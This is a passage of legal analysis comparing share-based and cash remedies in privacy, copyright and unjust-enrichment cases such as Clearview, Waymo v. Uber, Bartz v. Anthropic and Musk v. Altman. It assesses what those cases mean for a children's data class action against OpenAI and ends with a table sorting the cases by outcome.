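Judge Coleman gave the Clearview settlement final approval on 20 March 2025, mainly because the realistic alternative to equity was a bankrupt defendant. She also noted that the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, had accepted a similar settlement in *Uhl v. Thoroughbred Technology* (2002), in which landowners in a dispute over fibre-optic cables took a stake in a new company. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had already barred Clearview from serving most private customers, and Coleman thought the claims from outside Illinois were too weak to win an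 order restricting its business much further.

She compared the 23 percent with settlements by much larger companies under the same Illinois law. Facebook had paid $650 million, less than 1 percent of its market value. She used the comparison to show that Clearview's class had done well, but a percentage alone is a poor measure of what a class receives. One percent of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation would be worth more than 160 times the Clearview class's 23 percent stake.

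Two members of the nationwide class, represented by the advocacy group Public Citizen, appealed the approval of the Clearview settlement. The Seventh Circuit vacated the approval on 13 July 2026, so the settlement has no effect unless the parties agree on a new version and a judge approves it. By 5 December 2026 no outlet had reported a new deal or any payment to the class, though Clearview's lawyer had told the appeals court that the company had been setting aside revenue since the 2025 approval.

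In *In re Clearview AI*, Judge David Hamilton (2026) did not object to the equity itself. He wrote that uncertainty is inherent in this kind of settlement and that the class would gain if the company's value rose. The objectors had argued that the deal turned victims into shareholders. Hamilton took the argument seriously but said its weight depended on whether Clearview was breaking the law, which the objectors hadn't shown.

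The settlement failed because no one had represented the people who were getting one share. All eight original class representatives refused to support the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others, all of whom lived in states with larger allocations. Hamilton accepted that people with stronger claims might deserve more, but he couldn't tell whether a ten-to-one ratio was fair when the people getting less had no representative or lawyer of their own in the negotiations.

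The ruling helps Doe's lawyers somewhat, because an appeals court has now examined an equity-based payment and found it acceptable in principle. But the reasons for using equity don't apply as well to OpenAI. In *Injury Equity*, Schaack (2025) calls the arrangement a "future stakes settlement" and presents it as a way to recover something from companies that can't readily pay a judgment. OpenAI has raised enormous sums from investors and could pay a $500 million award in cash, so a judge would want to know why it shouldn't do so.

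Hamilton also called the nationwide claim for unjust enrichment, the claim most like Doe's, "speculative." He noted, as the Ninth Circuit had in *Mazza*, that the rules on unjust enrichment differ a good deal between states. He reasoned in part that Clearview had taken only photos that were already public. Doe can say that her children's messages were never public.

Dividing an award by tokens could create the same conflict that sank the Clearview deal. A formula that favours heavy users costs light users money, and a discount for people who lied about their age would set those members against the rest. The Seventh Circuit's decisions don't bind a judge in San Francisco, but Hamilton relied on *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), a Supreme Court decision, which does bind that judge. If Doe's case reaches a settlement, it would be sensible for each group to have its own representative before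 anyone discusses percentages.

Schaack has suggested letting class members buy and sell their stakes among themselves, an idea Hamilton called intriguing. Someone who needed money now, or who disliked profiting from the company, could sell to someone willing to wait. This might suit the adults in Doe's class but would be an odd option for a 12-year-old.

### Other settlements

Uber settled a trade secrets lawsuit in 2018 by paying with its own shares. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, had accused a former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, of downloading about 14,000 confidential files before he left to found a company that Uber then bought. On the fifth day of trial, Uber agreed to give Waymo 0.34 percent of its equity, worth about $245 million at the valuation the parties used, and to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its vehicles.

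Waymo's expert estimated its damages at about $1.9 billion, but Judge William Alsup didn't let the jury hear the estimate. The Uber shares Waymo received in the settlement were worth about 13 percent of that amount. No court decided that Waymo had a right to equity, and no judge had to find the settlement terms fair because the case wasn't a class action.

Waymo's case against Uber shows that shares can be a convenient way to settle a claim that someone misused valuable information. But Waymo was a single company with good lawyers, it was suing over specific trade secrets, and its parent already owned part of Uber. Unlike millions of teenagers, it could judge for itself what the shares were worth and had the money to wait until it could sell them.

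*Bartz v. Anthropic* led to the largest settlement so far over the data behind AI models. Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, over its use of their books. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use under copyright law but that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, all in cash, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025.

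The authors had a big advantage over Doe. Copyright law lets a court award at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of what the work contributed. With that many books, Anthropic faced a potentially ruinous verdict. The contract laws Doe relies on don't set fixed sums like these.

The settlement sets the same amount for each work, whether it is a short novel or a thousand-page history, so nobody has to count tokens or measure a book's influence on Claude. The total is about 0.8 percent of the $183 billion valuation at which Anthropic had just raised money, but the authors received no shares, and the deal covers only past conduct. If other cases about AI data follow this pattern, Doe's class would be more likely to receive a flat cash payment than a stake in OpenAI.

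The users in *In re Facebook Internet Tracking* also settled for cash. After the Ninth Circuit ruled for them in 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $90 million and delete the data it had wrongfully collected, and a judge approved the deal in 2022. That ruling is the appellate decision that helps Doe most, but it led to a much smaller payment per person than anything in her complaint implies, and the claim for profits never went to trial.

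Another settlement came from a dispute over a patient's cells. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from a tumour in Henrietta Lacks, a 30-year-old Black woman, without telling her. They were the first human cells found to keep multiplying in a laboratory, and companies still use them. Lacks died that year and was never paid. In 2021 her estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells products made with the cells, for unjust enrichment and demanded all its net profits from them. The company said the claim came decades too late. The two sides settled in August 2023 on confidential terms, before any court had decided whether the estate was entitled to the profits.

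### Allowed to proceed

The Lacks estate then sued Ultragenyx, a gene therapy company. In May 2024 Deborah Boardman, a federal judge in Baltimore, refused to dismiss the estate's claim for unjust enrichment.

John Moore lost a similar case in California in 1990, but he had claimed to own the cell line in dispute. The Lacks estate instead sought what Ultragenyx had gained from the cells, and Doe's lawyers have framed their claim the same way. Ultragenyx hadn't taken the cells itself, so the estate argued that it had profited from them while knowing where they came from. Doe's position is simpler in that respect because OpenAI collected the data directly. But no part of ChatGPT descends from one child's messages in the way that every cell in the Lacks line descends from one tumour.

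*Musk v. Altman* came closer to pricing one contributor's share of OpenAI. Elon Musk helped found the company in 2015, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI and Sam Altman had abandoned a commitment to remain a nonprofit and unjustly enriched themselves.

Musk's expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of the nonprofit's value. The Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that, on this basis, Musk claimed $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion from OpenAI, plus $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion from Microsoft for its gains as an investor. The OpenAI figures imply that the nonprofit's interest was worth about $131 billion to $146 billion. The lower claim against OpenAI was more than 1,700 times what Musk had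 given.

Wazzan based his percentage on Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before Musk left, the stake proposed for Musk in a 2017 plan for dividing the company, Musk's stake in his AI company xAI, and Musk's nonmonetary contributions. Wazzan didn't value the nonmonetary contributions separately.

OpenAI and Microsoft challenged nearly every step of Wazzan's analysis. In OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), they said he had picked xAI because it was the largest of Musk's stakes in five companies, and had no evidence for treating early donations as more valuable than later ones. They also argued that nobody could repeat his calculation because he never explained how the four factors combined. When they asked how much of the 50 to 75 percent came from the donations and how much from everything else, he said he hadn't "parsed it out".

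Despite these strong criticisms, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Wazzan testify in front of the jury, in a ruling titled *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She said the issue wasn't whether she agreed with him. She reasoned that valuing a Silicon Valley startup involves unusual factors, that the facts of the case were new, and that a complaint about cherry-picking affects how much weight a jury should give an expert, not whether it can hear from one. She also let him assume that OpenAI had done something wrong and estimate the gain on that basis.

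Doe's lawyers will want to use this ruling because it comes from the court where they filed, concerns the same company, and allowed a very rough estimate of how much of OpenAI's value came from one source. Gonzalez Rogers also relied on *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), in which a California appeals court held that investors who had helped a company's founders betray the plaintiff could have to give up the increase in the value of their stock. That holding would help Doe argue that a higher valuation is a gain, but it applied to stockholders, and she hasn't sued Microsoft or OpenAI's other investors.

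An expert for the children would have less evidence to draw on than Wazzan did. He could compare Musk with other founders, because founders and early backers of startups normally receive equity, and he could point to a plan that named Musk. Users of a free product don't normally receive equity. A judge might also be stricter with the children's expert. OpenAI points out in its filing that Gonzalez Rogers herself excluded an expert in an antitrust case against Apple for basing an estimate on a few selected data points.

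### Refused

Musk's claim failed on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with the claim against Microsoft.

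Neither Judge Gonzalez Rogers nor the jury decided whether Musk's contributions entitled anyone to part of OpenAI. The jury answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder. Musk said he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers thought that would be difficult, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI had argued that the time limit was three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI would probably use the two-year limit against older members of Doe's class. Most of the class is in a better position than Musk was, because he was an adult when he gave OpenAI money. Still, the verdict shows that OpenAI can defeat a very large claim without arguing about how much it gained.

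Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk wanted up to $134 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. By the time of the trial, he wasn't asking for a stake for himself. A ruling in his favour would have moved money within the group of companies that Doe is suing, rather than giving part of it to outsiders.

The refusal in *Rodriguez* is more damaging to Doe, because the judge there did rule on profits. The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026) reports that the jury had advised against the $2.36 billion award of profits. Judge Seeborg refused it in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief* (2026), finding that damages were an adequate remedy and that the estimate of Google's profits was poorly supported.

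Either reason would have been enough, so Doe's lawyers have to deal with both. They can answer the first by pointing out that the children lost no money. The second will be harder to answer, because the Google plaintiffs' estimate wasn't good enough even with access to the company's internal evidence, a full trial and a product with fairly measurable advertising revenue. Estimating what children's chats added to OpenAI's valuation looks considerably more difficult.

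Earlier lawsuits over OpenAI's training data have mostly ended before any court considered a remedy. In *P.M. v. OpenAI*, a June 2023 suit over text scraped from the web, the plaintiffs included children and alleged that OpenAI had deprived minors of the economic value of their data. Their lawyers suggested damages of $3 billion. The plaintiffs withdrew the case that September before any ruling, so the court never decided whether children's data has a value they can claim.

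Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a similar suit, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in May 2024, complaining that the plaintiffs had buried their legal claims in a document of nearly 200 pages, much of it about the dangers of AI in general. Doe's lawyers seem to have learned from this, because their case rests on a few statutes and one sign-up screen.

Programmers who sued OpenAI and Microsoft over source code lost for a different reason. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case in September 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The programmers wanted to argue about what had gone into the AI system, but they hadn't made it clear enough to the trial court that this was part of their claim. Doe states explicitly in her complaint that training is her main grievance. The ruling is a reason for her lawyers to spell out every theory they may need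 later, including a fallback claim for the reasonable value of the data if the claim to equity fails.

The table sorts the main cases by what the court did. *Rodriguez* and *Musk* each appear twice because different parts of them ended differently.

| What the court did | Shares or a stake | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered it after judgment | *Meinhard* (1928): half of a company, less one share for control | *Rodriguez* (2025): $425.7 million in damages |
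| Approved it in a settlement | *Clearview* (2025): a payment equal to 23 percent, vacated in 2026 | *Bartz* (2025): $1.5 billion, preliminary approval. *Facebook Internet Tracking* (2022): $90 million |
| Had no need to approve a private settlement | *Waymo* (2018): 0.34 percent of Uber | Lacks estate and Thermo Fisher (2023): amount confidential |
| Let the claim or evidence proceed | None | Lacks estate and Ultragenyx (2024). *Musk* (March 2026): expert's estimate of OpenAI's gains |
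| Refused it | None | *Rodriguez* (2026): $2.36 billion in profits. *Musk* (May 2026): too late |
| Made no ruling | None | *P.M.* (2023): plaintiffs withdrew |
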